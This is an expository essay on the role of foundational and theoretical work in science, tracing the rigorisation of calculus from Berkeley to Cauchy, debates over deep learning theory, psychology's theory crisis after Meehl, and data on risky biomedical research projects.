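Suppose a ball has rolled *x*² metres after *x* seconds. In the tenth of a second after *x* = 3 it rolls 9.61 − 9 = 0.61 metres, so its average speed is 6.1 metres per second. To find the speed at a single instant, mathematicians took an extremely small extra time *h* and divided the distance covered in that time by *h*:

((*x* + *h*)² − *x*²) / *h* = (2*xh* + *h*²) / *h* = 2*x* + *h*

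They then let *h* vanish, which left 2*x*, or 6 metres per second when *x* = 3.

The answer is right, but the philosopher George Berkeley objected in *The Analyst* (1734) that the method contradicts itself. It divides by *h*, which is allowed only if *h* is not zero, and then drops *h* at the end as if it were zero. Berkeley was defending religion. He addressed the book to an "infidel mathematician", probably the astronomer Edmund Halley, and argued that people who reasoned about "ghosts of departed quantities" had no grounds for calling faith unreasonable. He accepted that calculus gave correct results, but thought this was because its errors cancelled out.

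Newton called 2*x* an "ultimate ratio", a limit that the ratio approaches as closely as one likes but reaches only when the quantities vanish. Grabiner (1983), in *Who Gave You the Epsilon?*, considers this the best explanation of the eighteenth century. But neither Newton nor most of his followers translated it into algebra, so they could not use it in proofs.

### What mathematicians achieved anyway

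Eighteenth-century mathematicians used calculus to solve the equation for a vibrating string, calculate the motions of the planets, and formulate mechanics. They also invented new branches of calculus, such as the calculus of variations, which finds the curve that maximizes or minimizes a quantity.

Mathematicians could check much of their work with calculus against observation. In 1758 Alexis Clairaut calculated how far Jupiter and Saturn would delay Halley's comet, and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month. The comet reached that point on 13 March.

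Mathematicians could check results in pure mathematics against arithmetic. At about the time of Berkeley's book, Leonhard Euler found the sum of the reciprocals of the square numbers, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …. He started from the fact that if a polynomial's constant term is 1, the reciprocals of its roots add up to the negative of the coefficient of its linear term. For example, (1 − *u*/2)(1 − *u*/3) = 1 − 5*u*/6 + *u*²/6 has the roots 2 and 3, and 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6.

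The sine of *x* is *x* − *x*³/6 + *x*⁵/120 − …, and it is zero when *x* is 0, ±π, ±2π and so on. Dividing by *x* and writing *u* for *x*² gives

1 − *u*/6 + *u*²/120 − … = 0

with the roots π², 4π², 9π² and so on. Euler treated this endless series as a polynomial and concluded that 1/π² + 1/(4π²) + 1/(9π²) + … = 1/6. Multiplying both sides by π² gives the sum he wanted, π²/6, or about 1.644934.

Nothing justified treating the series that way. If we multiply it by *e*ᵘ, which is never zero, the roots stay the same but the coefficient of *u* becomes 5/6. The same reasoning then makes a sum of positive numbers equal to −5/6. But Euler had already calculated his sum to six decimal places by another method, and the two answers agreed. He also tried the new method on 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …, which Leibniz had found to equal π/4, and got the same result.

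According to Grabiner, mathematicians of the period were usually right even without an explicit foundation. They mostly dealt with power series and with functions of one variable that came from physical problems, where careless methods seldom fail. The best of them also had a deep sense of which methods to avoid.

Work on foundations probably earned eighteenth-century mathematicians little credit. They discussed foundations in introductions to books, in popular works and in philosophical writings, but not in research journals, where such work has appeared since Cauchy's time. The field therefore seems to have rewarded results more than foundations.

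### Why they turned to foundations

Several mathematicians responded to Berkeley, but Colin Maclaurin was the only leading one he prompted to spend much time on the problem. Interest grew towards the end of the century, partly because existing methods seemed to be reaching their limits. Joseph-Louis Lagrange called higher mathematics "decadent" in a letter of 1772. In 1784 he and his colleagues at the Berlin Academy offered a prize for a clear theory of the infinite in mathematics. Nobody solved the problem to Lagrange's satisfaction, though two entrants expanded their essays into books.

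Lagrange's own solution also failed. He defined derivatives through power series because he believed that every function has one, except perhaps at a few isolated points, and that the algebra of such series does not need limits. Cauchy later showed that this approach fails for the function that equals *e*^(−1/*x*²) when *x* ≠ 0 and 0 when *x* = 0. Every term of its power series at *x* = 0 is zero, although the function is zero nowhere else.

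Teaching was another cause. Mathematicians had often held positions at royal courts. As the courts declined, more of them taught science and engineering students, first in military schools and later at the École Polytechnique in Paris, founded by the French revolutionary government. Someone who teaches calculus from the beginning must say what a derivative is. Lagrange first took up foundations while teaching in Turin, and Cauchy's 1821 book came out of his lectures at the École Polytechnique. In American physics after 1945, teaching had the opposite effect, and lecturers with large classes dropped questions of interpretation, perhaps because they had a settled body of calculations to teach, while Lagrange and Cauchy were writing their own courses.

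Making calculus rigorous required suitable techniques as well as the desire for rigour. Eighteenth-century mathematicians often had to approximate, and they used inequalities to work out how large the error could be. Jean d'Alembert, for example, could calculate how far the total of a given number of terms of a series might be from the true sum. Cauchy reversed the question and asked how many terms would bring the error below any given size. Much of this work on approximation came after Berkeley's book, so a bigger effort on foundations in the 1730s would probably have failed.

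By the 1810s others were close to giving calculus rigorous foundations. Carl Friedrich Gauss treated one important series rigorously in 1816, and a year later Bernard Bolzano published a definition of continuity much like Cauchy's. Few people knew of Bolzano's work until the 1860s, which shows that good foundational work could go largely unnoticed even when the techniques for it existed.

### Cauchy's definition of a limit

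Cauchy promised to "make all uncertainty disappear" by stating exactly when each formula holds (quoted in Grabiner's *The Origins of Cauchy's Rigorous Calculus*). In 1821 he defined a limit in words, as the fixed value that the successive values of a variable approach, so that they end up differing from it by as little as one likes.

The wording resembles Newton's, but Cauchy turned it into inequalities when he needed it in a proof. In modern notation, the derivative of a function *f* at *x* is the number *L* such that for every positive *ε*, however small, there is a positive *δ* for which

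|(*f*(*x* + *h*) − *f*(*x*))/*h* − *L*| < *ε* whenever 0 < |*h*| < *δ*

For *x*², the ratio is 2*x* + *h*, which differs from 2*x* by *h*. Keeping *h* smaller than *ε* keeps the difference below *ε*, so we can take *δ* = *ε*. This answers Berkeley because *h* is never zero when we divide by it, and we do not have to drop it at the end. The ratio does not have to equal 2*x*, which is the one number it approaches in this sense.

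Infinitesimals, the infinitely small quantities that Leibniz had used, turned out to be defensible too. In the 1960s Abraham Robinson built a rigorous number system that contains them. In his system *h* is infinitely small but not zero, and the derivative is the "standard part" of 2*x* + *h*, the ordinary number nearest to it. *Who Gave You the Cauchy-Weierstrass Tale?* therefore describes a "dual history" of rigorous calculus, with infinitesimals as one of its two strands. Robinson's result also helps explain why the old methods were so reliable, since much of what their users did was close to valid.

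### A false theorem and its repair

In his book, Cauchy wrongly claimed that if the terms of an infinite series are continuous functions and the series converges, its sum is also continuous. (Roughly, the graph of a continuous function has no jumps.) He argued that the sum of the first *n* terms is continuous and the remainder is tiny if *n* is large, so a small change in *x* can change the total only slightly.

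In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel pointed out in a footnote that the theorem has exceptions, and gave this one:

sin *x* − (sin 2*x*)/2 + (sin 3*x*)/3 − …

Every term is continuous. The sum equals *x*/2 between −π and π, so it climbs towards π/2, about 1.57, as *x* approaches π. At π itself the sum is 0, and just beyond π it is close to −1.57.

Abel's example is a Fourier series. Joseph Fourier had been using sums of sines and cosines to study heat since 1807, and held that they could represent functions with jumps. Euler's generation had seldom needed such functions, so the old intuitions about calculus were less reliable in Fourier's work on heat.

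A simpler case shows where Cauchy's argument fails. In the series *x* + (*x*² − *x*) + (*x*³ − *x*²) + …, the first *n* terms add up to *x*ⁿ. As *n* grows, this total approaches 0 for any *x* from 0 up to but not including 1, but it stays at 1 when *x* = 1, so the sum of the series jumps from 0 to 1 there. Getting the total below 0.01 takes 7 terms at *x* = 0.5, 44 at *x* = 0.9 and 459 at *x* = 0.99. Cauchy's argument needs a single *n* that is large enough for every *x*, but none exists because the number of terms required grows without limit as *x* approaches 1.

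Requiring uniform convergence repairs the theorem. It means that for every *ε* we can choose a single *n*, the same for all values of *x*, so that the remainder after *n* or more terms is smaller than *ε*. The difference between the sums at two nearby points has three parts: the remainder at one point, the remainder at the other, and the change in the total of the first *n* terms. We can make each part smaller than *ε*/3, so the whole difference is smaller than *ε* and the sum is continuous. George Stokes and Philipp Seidel independently identified versions of the missing condition in the late 1840s, and Cauchy corrected his theorem in 1853. Grabiner writes that in the 1820s it was not at all clear how much depended on the distinction between convergence and uniform convergence.

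### When waiting is cheap

Calculus could do without foundations for so long because its users could quickly check many of their answers against arithmetic or observation. They could also recover from mistakes. Cauchy's false theorem stood for five years before Abel published an exception, and mathematicians could then correct whatever they had based on it. They also had no deadline for making calculus rigorous. Most results were already right, so a rigorous proof in 1750 would have been little more useful than the same proof in 1821, and much harder to find.

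Waiting had some drawbacks. Lagrange's complaint suggests that progress was slowing by the 1770s, and nobody before Cauchy had a general proof that the area under a continuous curve exists as a definite number. Soares rightly counts Cauchy's overhaul as a success for deconfusion, but it could hardly have come a century earlier. For most of the eighteenth century, mathematicians had little incentive to work on foundations and were probably right not to do much of it.

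### The "alchemy" dispute

Researchers have had a similar argument about deep learning. A deep-learning system is a network with many layers of simple units, and training adjusts its numerical weights until it makes few errors on a set of examples. The usual training method, gradient descent, uses calculus to find the derivative of the error with respect to each weight, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

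In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for an older paper written with Benjamin Recht. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he said (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but they barely understood.

Days later, in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht and Rahimi (2017) explained that they wanted better experiments more than theorems. They thought experimenting had come to mean beating benchmarks (standard tests) or "trying things until they work". They wanted controlled experiments like those of physicists, but did not want the field to slow down. As a sign of how little researchers understood, they pointed out that adding the same numbers in a different order could lead gradient descent to a drastically different solution. Another of their examples turned out to be an ordinary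 software bug. Their complaint was therefore only partly about conceptual foundations.

Yann LeCun of Facebook replied that the comparison was insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope preceded the theory of optics, and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He also thought demanding theory too early had already done harm. Researchers had abandoned neural networks, which worked well in many situations, for more than ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. Instead, they chose methods they could prove things about, which LeCun compared to looking for lost keys under a street light. The streetlight effect can therefore distort theoretical work as well as quick experiments.

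LeCun's steam engine example can also support the other side. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, draws the lesson from its history that people needed a scientific understanding of the engines to prevent disasters. Nobody can undo a boiler explosion, so trial and error is a dangerous way to learn about boilers. Cryptography is also a difficult case for LeCun's argument. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares the subject before Claude Shannon's work to alchemy. People had no quick way to tell that a cipher was weak, because they might never find out that an enemy was reading their messages.

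### The theory of deep learning in 2026

More theory would not necessarily have helped if it had been the wrong theory. Before 2016 many theorists hoped to explain deep learning with the classical idea that if a method can learn only rules that are fairly simple for the amount of data, a rule that fits the examples will probably work on new cases too. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026) recounts how Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues undermined that hope. They gave images random labels, so that a picture of a cat might be labelled a truck, and trained standard networks on them. On a set of small images, the networks memorised the labels almost perfectly, and training took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the true labels. On a much larger set, a network learned 95.2% of the random labels. Yet the same kinds of network, trained the same way on true labels, did well on new images,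 so their success could not come from an inability to learn complicated rules.

Theorists have since found some regularities. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that these are the beginnings of a "learning mechanics", comparable to mechanics in physics. One regularity concerns the curvature of the error as a function of the weights. Suppose the error is ½*λw*², where *w* is a weight's distance from its best value and *λ* is the curvature. The derivative is *λw*, so a step at learning rate *η* changes *w* to (1 − *ηλ*)*w*. If *λ* is greater than 2/*η*, the factor is below −1, and each step overshoots by more than the last. In experiments that use all the data at every step, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/*η* and then stays near it. Theorists can largely explain why it stays there, but not why it rises in realistic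 networks.

The clearest practical success also concerns the learning rate. With the usual settings, the best rate changes with the network's width, and searching for it in a very large network takes a lot of compute. Theorists worked out how the settings should scale so that a network still learns useful features as its width goes to infinity. With this scaling, the best rate hardly changes with width, so engineers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

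Other basic facts are still unexplained. As researchers add data, computing power or weights, a network's error falls along a regular curve called a power law. They can use this curve to forecast the result of an expensive training run, but no theory reliably predicts how steep it will be. Simon and colleagues compare such laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers used long before Newton explained them.

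Although they are optimists, Simon and colleagues concede that training and using large models is still "more alchemy than science". A critical response, *Quick paper review*, finds little practical benefit from their kind of theory except in scaling settings such as the learning rate, which it says engineers could have worked out by experiment or with toy models. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) write that practice has "far outpaced" theory. The theories they review rely heavily on idealised limits, such as infinitely wide networks, and extending them to finite networks and finite data is still a major task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes deep learning theory as "plural rather than unified by a single theorem".

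Incentives appear to play a part. In the conference talk *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, Telgarsky asks senior researchers to state their hiring and promotion requirements explicitly and advises junior theorists to hedge. He also asks where anyone could publish a speculative theory of why neural networks work on new cases. These are one theorist's concerns, and they do not show how many people have left or avoided the subject.

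Deep learning has so far advanced quickly despite its lack of theory. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) attributes this to a tight feedback loop in which researchers measure systems on benchmarks and then improve them against the same benchmarks. These checks are less dependable than Euler's arithmetic. In one well-known example, image classifiers recognised cows much more easily on grass than on a beach because they had learned to rely on the background.

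Nguyen thinks that AI alignment depends more on clear concepts and scientific understanding than capability does, because it also concerns what a system must not do. Researchers need to know whether a system will keep to its intended objectives in conditions unlike its training. They cannot learn this from benchmark scores alone. A powerful system that failed could do catastrophic harm before anyone could correct the mistake.

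## Psychology: many experiments and little theory

People who used calculus before it was rigorous could often find out quickly whether an answer was right. Psychologists run experiments all the time, but Paul Meehl (1978) argued in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* that experiments did little to sort good theories from bad in the "soft" areas of his field, such as social, clinical and personality psychology. Researchers there seldom refuted a theory or made it part of established knowledge, and theories instead faded away as people lost interest.

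When Meehl was a student, around 1940, the journals were full of articles on "level of aspiration", which is roughly how much people demand of themselves. Psychologists expected it to explain everything from mental illness to politics. By the 1970s textbooks barely mentioned it, although nobody had shown it was wrong. In the 1960s the fashionable topic was the "risky shift", the idea that groups take bigger risks than individuals. A reviewer who went through 196 papers on it concluded that psychologists still did not know how real groups compare with individuals.

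### How a false theory can pass half its tests

Psychologists usually test a theory by predicting that one group will score higher than another. They then try to reject the null hypothesis that the groups do not differ. By convention, a result is statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. Meehl called reliance on this method "one of the worst things that ever happened in the history of psychology".

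Meehl objected that the null hypothesis is almost always false, whatever the theory. *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (Meehl, 1967) described data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school students, covering 45 miscellaneous variables that included birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. Of the 990 possible pairs of variables, 91% had a statistically significant relationship. Most things about people are slightly related to most other things, so a significant result may show only that the sample was large.

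Meehl then imagined drawing theories at random from one urn and experiments from another, so that the theories have no connection with the results. Each experiment involves some real difference, and the theory paired with it predicts the direction. If the samples are large enough to detect every difference, a worthless theory succeeds half the time.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the real difference between two groups is 0.1 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) and is equally likely to be in either direction. One worthless theory predicts only that the first group will score higher, and passes if the result is statistically significant in that direction. Another predicts that the first group will score exactly 0.3 standard deviations higher, and passes if 0.3 falls within the result's 95% margin of error.

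| People in each group | Chance that the vague theory passes | Chance that the precise theory passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 66% |
| 500 | 24% | 6% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 0% |

Better data eventually rule out the precise theory but make it easier for the vague one to pass. Meehl thought this was the main difference between psychology and physics, where theories usually predict numbers or the shape of a curve. In the example, even a theory that always got the direction right would pass at most twice as often as the worthless vague one, so one success can at most double the odds in its favour.

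Repeating such tests helps less than one might expect. With very large samples, a worthless theory has about a 17% chance of passing at least seven out of ten tests. Meehl complained that reviewers would call a theory with that record fairly well supported. He thought the three failures should count for much more than the seven successes.

Significance tests work better in farming research than in psychology. If plots treated with potash yield more corn than untreated plots, about the only conclusion to draw is that the potash helped. But a difference between two groups of students may fit many theories of the mind. Meehl conceded that his argument is less convincing for experiments that assign people to groups at random, though he thought it still held. Predicting the direction of a difference can also be impressive if everyone else expects the opposite.

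### Counting theories in a leading journal

McPhetres, Albayrak-Aydemir and colleagues (2021), in *A decade of theory as reflected in Psychological Science (2009–2019)*, measured how often psychologists say they are testing a theory. They ran a computer search on the 2,225 articles with original data that this leading journal published in those years, and found that 1,605 used the word "theory" or "theories". Two readers who did not know the study's purpose then examined each of the 1,605, and a third settled disagreements.

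Only a third of the 1,605 articles (24% of the full set) named a particular theory, and about 15% (11% of the full set) claimed to test a prediction from one. Yet the journal lists general theoretical significance among its main criteria for publication. The articles mentioned 359 theories, most in only one article. The most common, with 27 mentions, was signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell signals from noise. Researchers often use it to analyse data.

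These figures are rough. The two readers initially agreed only 74% of the time on whether an article claimed to test a theory, which is not much better than chance. The search also missed theories that go by other names. In a further check, 9% of all the articles used the word "hypothesis" for what was actually a theory. But even if none of these were in the first group, only about a third of the articles would have named a theory. Some of the rest may have been good descriptive research, which doesn't need a theory.

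### Diagnoses after the replication crisis

In the 2010s psychologists repeated many published experiments and often failed to get the same results. Most of the proposed remedies concerned statistics and reporting, but some psychologists thought weak theories were also to blame.

*Addressing the theory crisis in psychology* (Oberauer and Lewandowsky, 2019) gives the example of a theory that abstract ideas are grounded in bodily sensations, so that producing the sensation can influence people's judgement. Researchers had reported that holding a cup of hot coffee made people rate someone else as warmer, and that turning rolls of kitchen paper clockwise made them more open to new experiences. Neither finding held up when others repeated the experiments. But the theory implies only that some effects of this kind exist, so after a failure a researcher can reasonably say that this was the wrong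 sensation or the wrong judgement, and try another.

Oberauer and Lewandowsky used invented probabilities to compare this kind of search with a strict test. In both cases the theory has a 50% chance of being true, and a study detects 80% of real effects but reports an effect in 5% of cases where there is none. With the loose theory, each hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true if the theory is true and a 2% chance if the theory is false. About six out of 100 hypotheses are therefore true. Studies find about five of them and produce about five false alarms, so only 51% of the positive results are real.

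A strict theory implies that the hypothesis must be true. If the theory has a 50% chance of being true, and the hypothesis still has a 20% chance when the theory is false, 60 out of 100 hypotheses are true. Studies find 48 of these and produce two false alarms, so 96% of the positive results are real. One failed study lowers the strict theory's chance of being true from 50% to 20%, but the loose theory's only to 48%. Oberauer and Lewandowsky saw some value in loose searches, since astronomers look for planets around other stars in much the same way. The problem is testing each idea once and judging the result by standards designed for strict tests.

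Muthukrishna and Henrich (2019) argued in *A problem in theory* that psychology lacked a general framework for generating hypotheses across different areas. Without one, research programmes grow out of personal intuitions, and it is hard to tell which findings are surprising enough to need extra checking.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer complained for years that much of what psychologists called theory was only a substitute for it. *Surrogates for Theory*, his article for the Association for Psychological Science, lists substitutes such as one-word explanations, restatements of the thing to be explained, and pairs of opposites like "fast" and "slow" thinking. For example, a psychologist might say that people overeat because they lack self-control, when the only evidence that they lack it is that they overeat. Such an explanation fits almost anything that has already happened but does not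 predict anything new.

Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues argued in *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* (2020) that psychologists were testing hypotheses too early. To learn anything about a theory from an experiment, researchers need clear concepts, valid measures of them, an account of what causes what, and some idea of when the theory applies. Social psychologists, for example, borrowed the word "priming" from colleagues who used it for effects lasting seconds, and applied it to effects that supposedly lasted months. When a replication fails, the two sides often cannot agree on what the theory is.

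### What psychologists learn and get credit for

In 1967 Meehl described how a researcher could build a successful career under these conditions. The researcher designs a clever experiment and, if it fails, blames an assumption about the method. The next experiment tests that assumption but relies on another that is just as easy to blame. The researcher eventually has a long list of publications and a full professorship, but has added hardly any lasting knowledge. Every experiment can become an article, whereas months spent deciding what a term should mean may produce nothing to report. Such habits could spread without anyone choosing them if the laboratories that publish most also train the most new researchers.

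Psychologists also teach their students how to test theories but not how to construct them, as Gigerenzer (2010) wrote in *Personal Reflections on Theory and Psychology*. In *Can psychology learn from the natural sciences* (2024), he added that psychologists want theories but also want to avoid the effort, the time and the risk of being refuted. The usual significance test makes these easier to avoid, because researchers can reject the null hypothesis without saying exactly what they expect instead.

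Psychologists also give more attention to the qualities of a questionnaire that are easy to measure. There are standard formulas for reliability, which is how consistent a questionnaire's results are, but psychologists disagree on how to establish validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, cite a review of a random sample of articles in a major personality and social psychology journal, most of which gave no evidence of validity. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measurable and unmeasurable tasks would predict this kind of imbalance.

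The reforms that followed the replication crisis may have strengthened psychology's emphasis on experiments over theory. Many researchers now preregister their studies by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Some journals also decide whether to accept a study before its authors know the results. These rules make it harder to present a lucky finding as a successful prediction, but they govern how a hypothesis is tested, not the concepts behind it. Scheel and colleagues found that even highly motivated researchers could not say how large an effect their theory predicted, so they filled in the forms with conventional values such as half a standard deviation. The forms at least made the gap visible. Among the articles from 2014 onwards in McPhetres and colleagues' sample, about 11% were preregistered, and the rate was similar whether or not they named a theory.

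Offering a place to publish other kinds of work was not enough to correct this. In 2013, the journal *Cortex* introduced the practice of accepting papers before their results are known. It later created a format for open-ended research, called Exploratory Reports, but received few suitable submissions. Scheel and colleagues suggest that researchers had little guidance on how to do such work well or judge it.

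Most of this evidence is psychologists' testimony about their own field. Their accounts make it plausible that incentives favour quick experiments, but do not measure what a psychologist loses by working on concepts instead.

### Phenomena or theory first

More work on theory would not help much if it produced more theories of the usual kind. Eronen and Bringmann cite a book that lists 83 theories of behaviour change alone, and a review that found more than 30 concepts related to people's sense of control. Psychologists therefore disagree about what to do next.

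Oberauer and Lewandowsky want theories written as computer models, so that anyone can derive the predictions. Robinaugh, Haslbeck and colleagues, in *Invisible Hands and Fine Calipers*, also recommend formal models for building theories. The handicap principle in biology shows how such models can help. It holds that an animal's signal is reliable because producing it handicaps the animal. According to Scheel and colleagues, many biologists found the idea implausible, and the first mathematical models of it did not give the predictions its inventor claimed. After a decade of work, some models showed the conditions under which it made sense, and researchers then tested it in those conditions. Without the models, biologists might have rejected the idea outright.

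Eronen and Bringmann doubt that formal models will achieve much while psychologists have so few reliable findings. Charles Darwin's theory of evolution had to fit evidence from fossils, island birds and animal breeding that other people could check, and this evidence ruled out most alternatives. In many areas of psychology, little is known with that much confidence, which leaves many theories that fit the facts equally well. Reliable findings can also be useful without an agreed explanation. Psychologists have strong evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but still dispute what causes it.

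Theory can also come too early. Meehl later pointed out that Francis Crick and James Watson, however ingenious they were, could not have worked out the structure of DNA before chemists could show that two of its components always occur in equal amounts. Similarly, Cauchy could not have made calculus rigorous without the methods of approximation that earlier mathematicians had developed.

However, researchers need concepts before they can collect reliable findings, because they have to decide which cases are alike. Two people can both have a diagnosis of major depression without sharing a single symptom, so a study of "depressed people" may cover several conditions. Researchers don't have to define every term before doing any experiments, though, because concepts and findings can improve together, as they did in research on memory. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus treated memory as one thing.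 Later psychologists separated memory for events from memory for facts, and they still revise these categories as new evidence appears. Meehl also thought that exact definitions were usually out of reach in the soft areas, and that quick definitions made to suit a measurement were seldom of theoretical interest.

### Whether the subject allows general theories

Meehl blamed the difficulty of the subject as well as significance tests. He wrote that in ten minutes he had thought of 20 reasons why the human mind is hard to study scientifically. For example, small accidents can have large effects on a life, and people change each other's behaviour.

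*Redefining Science* attributes psychology's weaker theories mainly to the complexity of its subject and rejects the idea that the field is merely young. When a subject is very complex, a theory can hardly be both general and precise. *Beyond Statistical Ritual*, the introduction to a special journal issue on Meehl's article, is closer to the view that the field's age matters. It compares psychology in Meehl's time to other maturing sciences whose guiding theories have come into doubt.

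*There Is No Theory Crisis in Psychological Science*, which was still awaiting publication in January 2025, repeats the argument from complexity. It argues that "crisis" is the wrong word because psychologists have known about the shortcomings of their theories for decades, and that critics overlook how much psychologists have learned about mental processes and their effects. On this view, formal models can improve predictions, but they are not theories, and theories in psychology will always fall short of those in physics.

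If that is right, psychologists may be wise not to spend much more effort looking for general laws. But the complexity of their subject is a weaker excuse for vague terms and unchecked questionnaires, because it makes confusing one thing with another easier.

In January 2026 the statistician Andrew Gelman, a longstanding critic of significance tests, took a middle position in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and*. He admits he had read Meehl's 1967 article many times without noticing its main point, which is in italics in the first paragraph. Gelman accepts Meehl's contrast between psychology and physics but doesn't want psychologists to imitate physicists, because he thinks any exact law of human behaviour would be a gross oversimplification. He suggests that they build the best model they can, expect it to be wrong, and collect data until they can improve it. They would then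 avoid wasting effort on null hypotheses that nobody believes, and wouldn't have to wait for a grand theory.

### What clearer concepts might have saved

Research on ego depletion gives some idea of how useful earlier work on concepts could have been. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues published evidence that self-control uses up a limited resource. People who have just resisted a plate of cookies, for example, should do worse on a difficult puzzle. Hundreds of studies seemed to support this. But in 2016 many laboratories ran the same preregistered experiment and found an average effect of only 0.04 standard deviations.

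Eronen and Bringmann note that researchers had never clearly defined self-control or validated the tasks that were meant to use it up. In one of the most common tasks, participants crossed out letters according to complicated rules. Psychologists did not test this task systematically until a 2019 study, in which they found no evidence that it affected self-control.

That study needed no general theory of the mind, and somebody could probably have done it twenty years earlier. It would have taken little work compared with the hundreds of experiments that relied on unvalidated tasks. Critics discuss ego depletion because it went wrong, so it may not be typical, just as Bell's theorem is not typical of work on quantum foundations. But when so many studies depend on one concept, checking it early takes little work and can prevent much wasted effort, and psychologists were probably wrong to do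 so little of it.

Even a valid task would have left some questions about ego depletion unanswered. Resisting cookies may also make people angry or less motivated, and psychologists have no way to change only self-control.

Building a concept from scratch takes much longer than checking a task. Scheel and colleagues describe a research group that studies *kama muta*, the feeling of being moved or touched. The group began with historical texts, interviews, diaries and observations of different cultures, then developed a questionnaire and validated it with data from 19 countries. The researchers first thought the feeling arises when a close relationship suddenly becomes closer. They then found that music could produce it in people who were alone, so they changed the theory to include being reminded of a relationship. When Scheel and colleagues wrote, the group still could not test this properly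 because it had no reliable way to produce the supposed cause in a laboratory.

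## Biomedical research: what risky projects earn their authors

As in psychology, nobody has measured what biomedical researchers lose by working on concepts. But there are figures on a related choice, between projects that stay close to existing knowledge and projects that try something new.

### Counting links between chemicals

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) analysed 6,455,756 abstracts from MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical articles. The library labels articles with the chemicals they discuss. Foster and colleagues linked two chemicals whenever they appeared in the same article. By 2008 their network had about 181,000 chemicals and 85 million links. An algorithm then grouped chemicals that often appear together into clusters, which roughly match subfields.

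This let them assign every link to one of five strategies. A "jump" involves a chemical that is new to the network. A "new consolidation" connects two known chemicals from the same cluster for the first time, and a "new bridge" connects two from different clusters. "Repeat consolidations" and "repeat bridges" are links of these two kinds that earlier articles had already made. In 2007, for example, researchers reported that a small protein fragment protects neurons against kainic acid, a nerve poison. Both substances were already in the neurobiology cluster, but nobody had linked them, so this was a new consolidation.

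Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of links repeated known ones, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% were jumps. These shares hardly changed, even though the number of untried links for every known one rose from 22 to 188. Most untried links are surely not worth studying, and a paper that repeats a known link, such as the one between insulin and glucose, can still report something new. But if scientists had been responding to the growing number of opportunities, the share of new links should have risen.

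The figures cover only published work. If risky projects fail more often, scientists attempt more of them than these shares suggest.

### How often a risky project must succeed

Foster and colleagues compared citations in the three years after publication, using articles from 1983 to 2002. Articles that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average. Those with a new link but no new chemical received 11.00, and those with a new chemical received 12.90. Risky work that got published therefore received more citations on average, but a project that fails completely receives none.

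Suppose a scientist wants as many citations as possible on average and does not mind risk. The expected number is the chance of publication, *p*, times the average for that type of project. A new project is as good as a repeat project when

*p*(new) × 11.00 = *p*(repeat) × 8.38

so *p*(new) must be 8.38/11.00, or 0.76, times *p*(repeat). For a jump the figure is 8.38/12.90, or 0.65. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that 80% of repeat projects succeed.

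| Type of project | Average citations | Success rate needed, relative to repeat projects | Success rate needed if repeat projects succeed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | 1 | 80% |
| New | 11.00 | 0.76 | 61% |
| Jump | 12.90 | 0.65 | 52% |

Foster and colleagues doubt that risky projects succeed this often, and conclude that playing safe probably earns more citations on average. This is a judgement, because they had no data on failures. Their conclusion also depends on how long projects take. If a jump took twice as long as a repeat project, it would need to succeed 1.3 times as often, which is impossible when repeat projects succeed 80% of the time. But scientists can sometimes salvage a modest paper from a failed project, which would make risk more attractive.

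Citation counts also varied more for articles with rarer kinds of link. Someone who needs a steady record to keep a job might therefore avoid a risky project even if it would receive slightly more citations on average.

### Prizes as a reason to gamble

Foster and colleagues studied the winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry, from specialist awards to the Nobel Prizes, to find out why some scientists choose risky projects when safe ones are better rewarded. They collected 241,176 articles that 7,594 winners had written in the 30 years before their awards. These articles contained more jumps and new consolidations than usual, as did the most highly cited articles. The differences were small in absolute terms but substantial relative to how rare such links are. The researchers concluded that scientists occasionally gamble on an extraordinary success. Kitcher's prize-seeking chemists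 behave in much the same way when some of them leave the crowded method for the unpopular one.

But these data show only that winners took more risks than most scientists. They don't show how likely risk-takers were to win. Talent, money or a secure job could make a person more likely both to take risks and to win prizes. Foster and colleagues suggest making early-career jobs depend less on output, or funding people instead of projects, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does. However, their data cannot show whether longer or looser funding changes which projects scientists choose.

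### How reviewers score novel proposals

Scientists usually need a grant to pursue a risky project. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran part of a real grant competition at an American medical school to study how reviewers treat novel ideas. They invited short proposals for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease and received 150. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 accomplished researchers, only some of whom worked on these diseases. This gave 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

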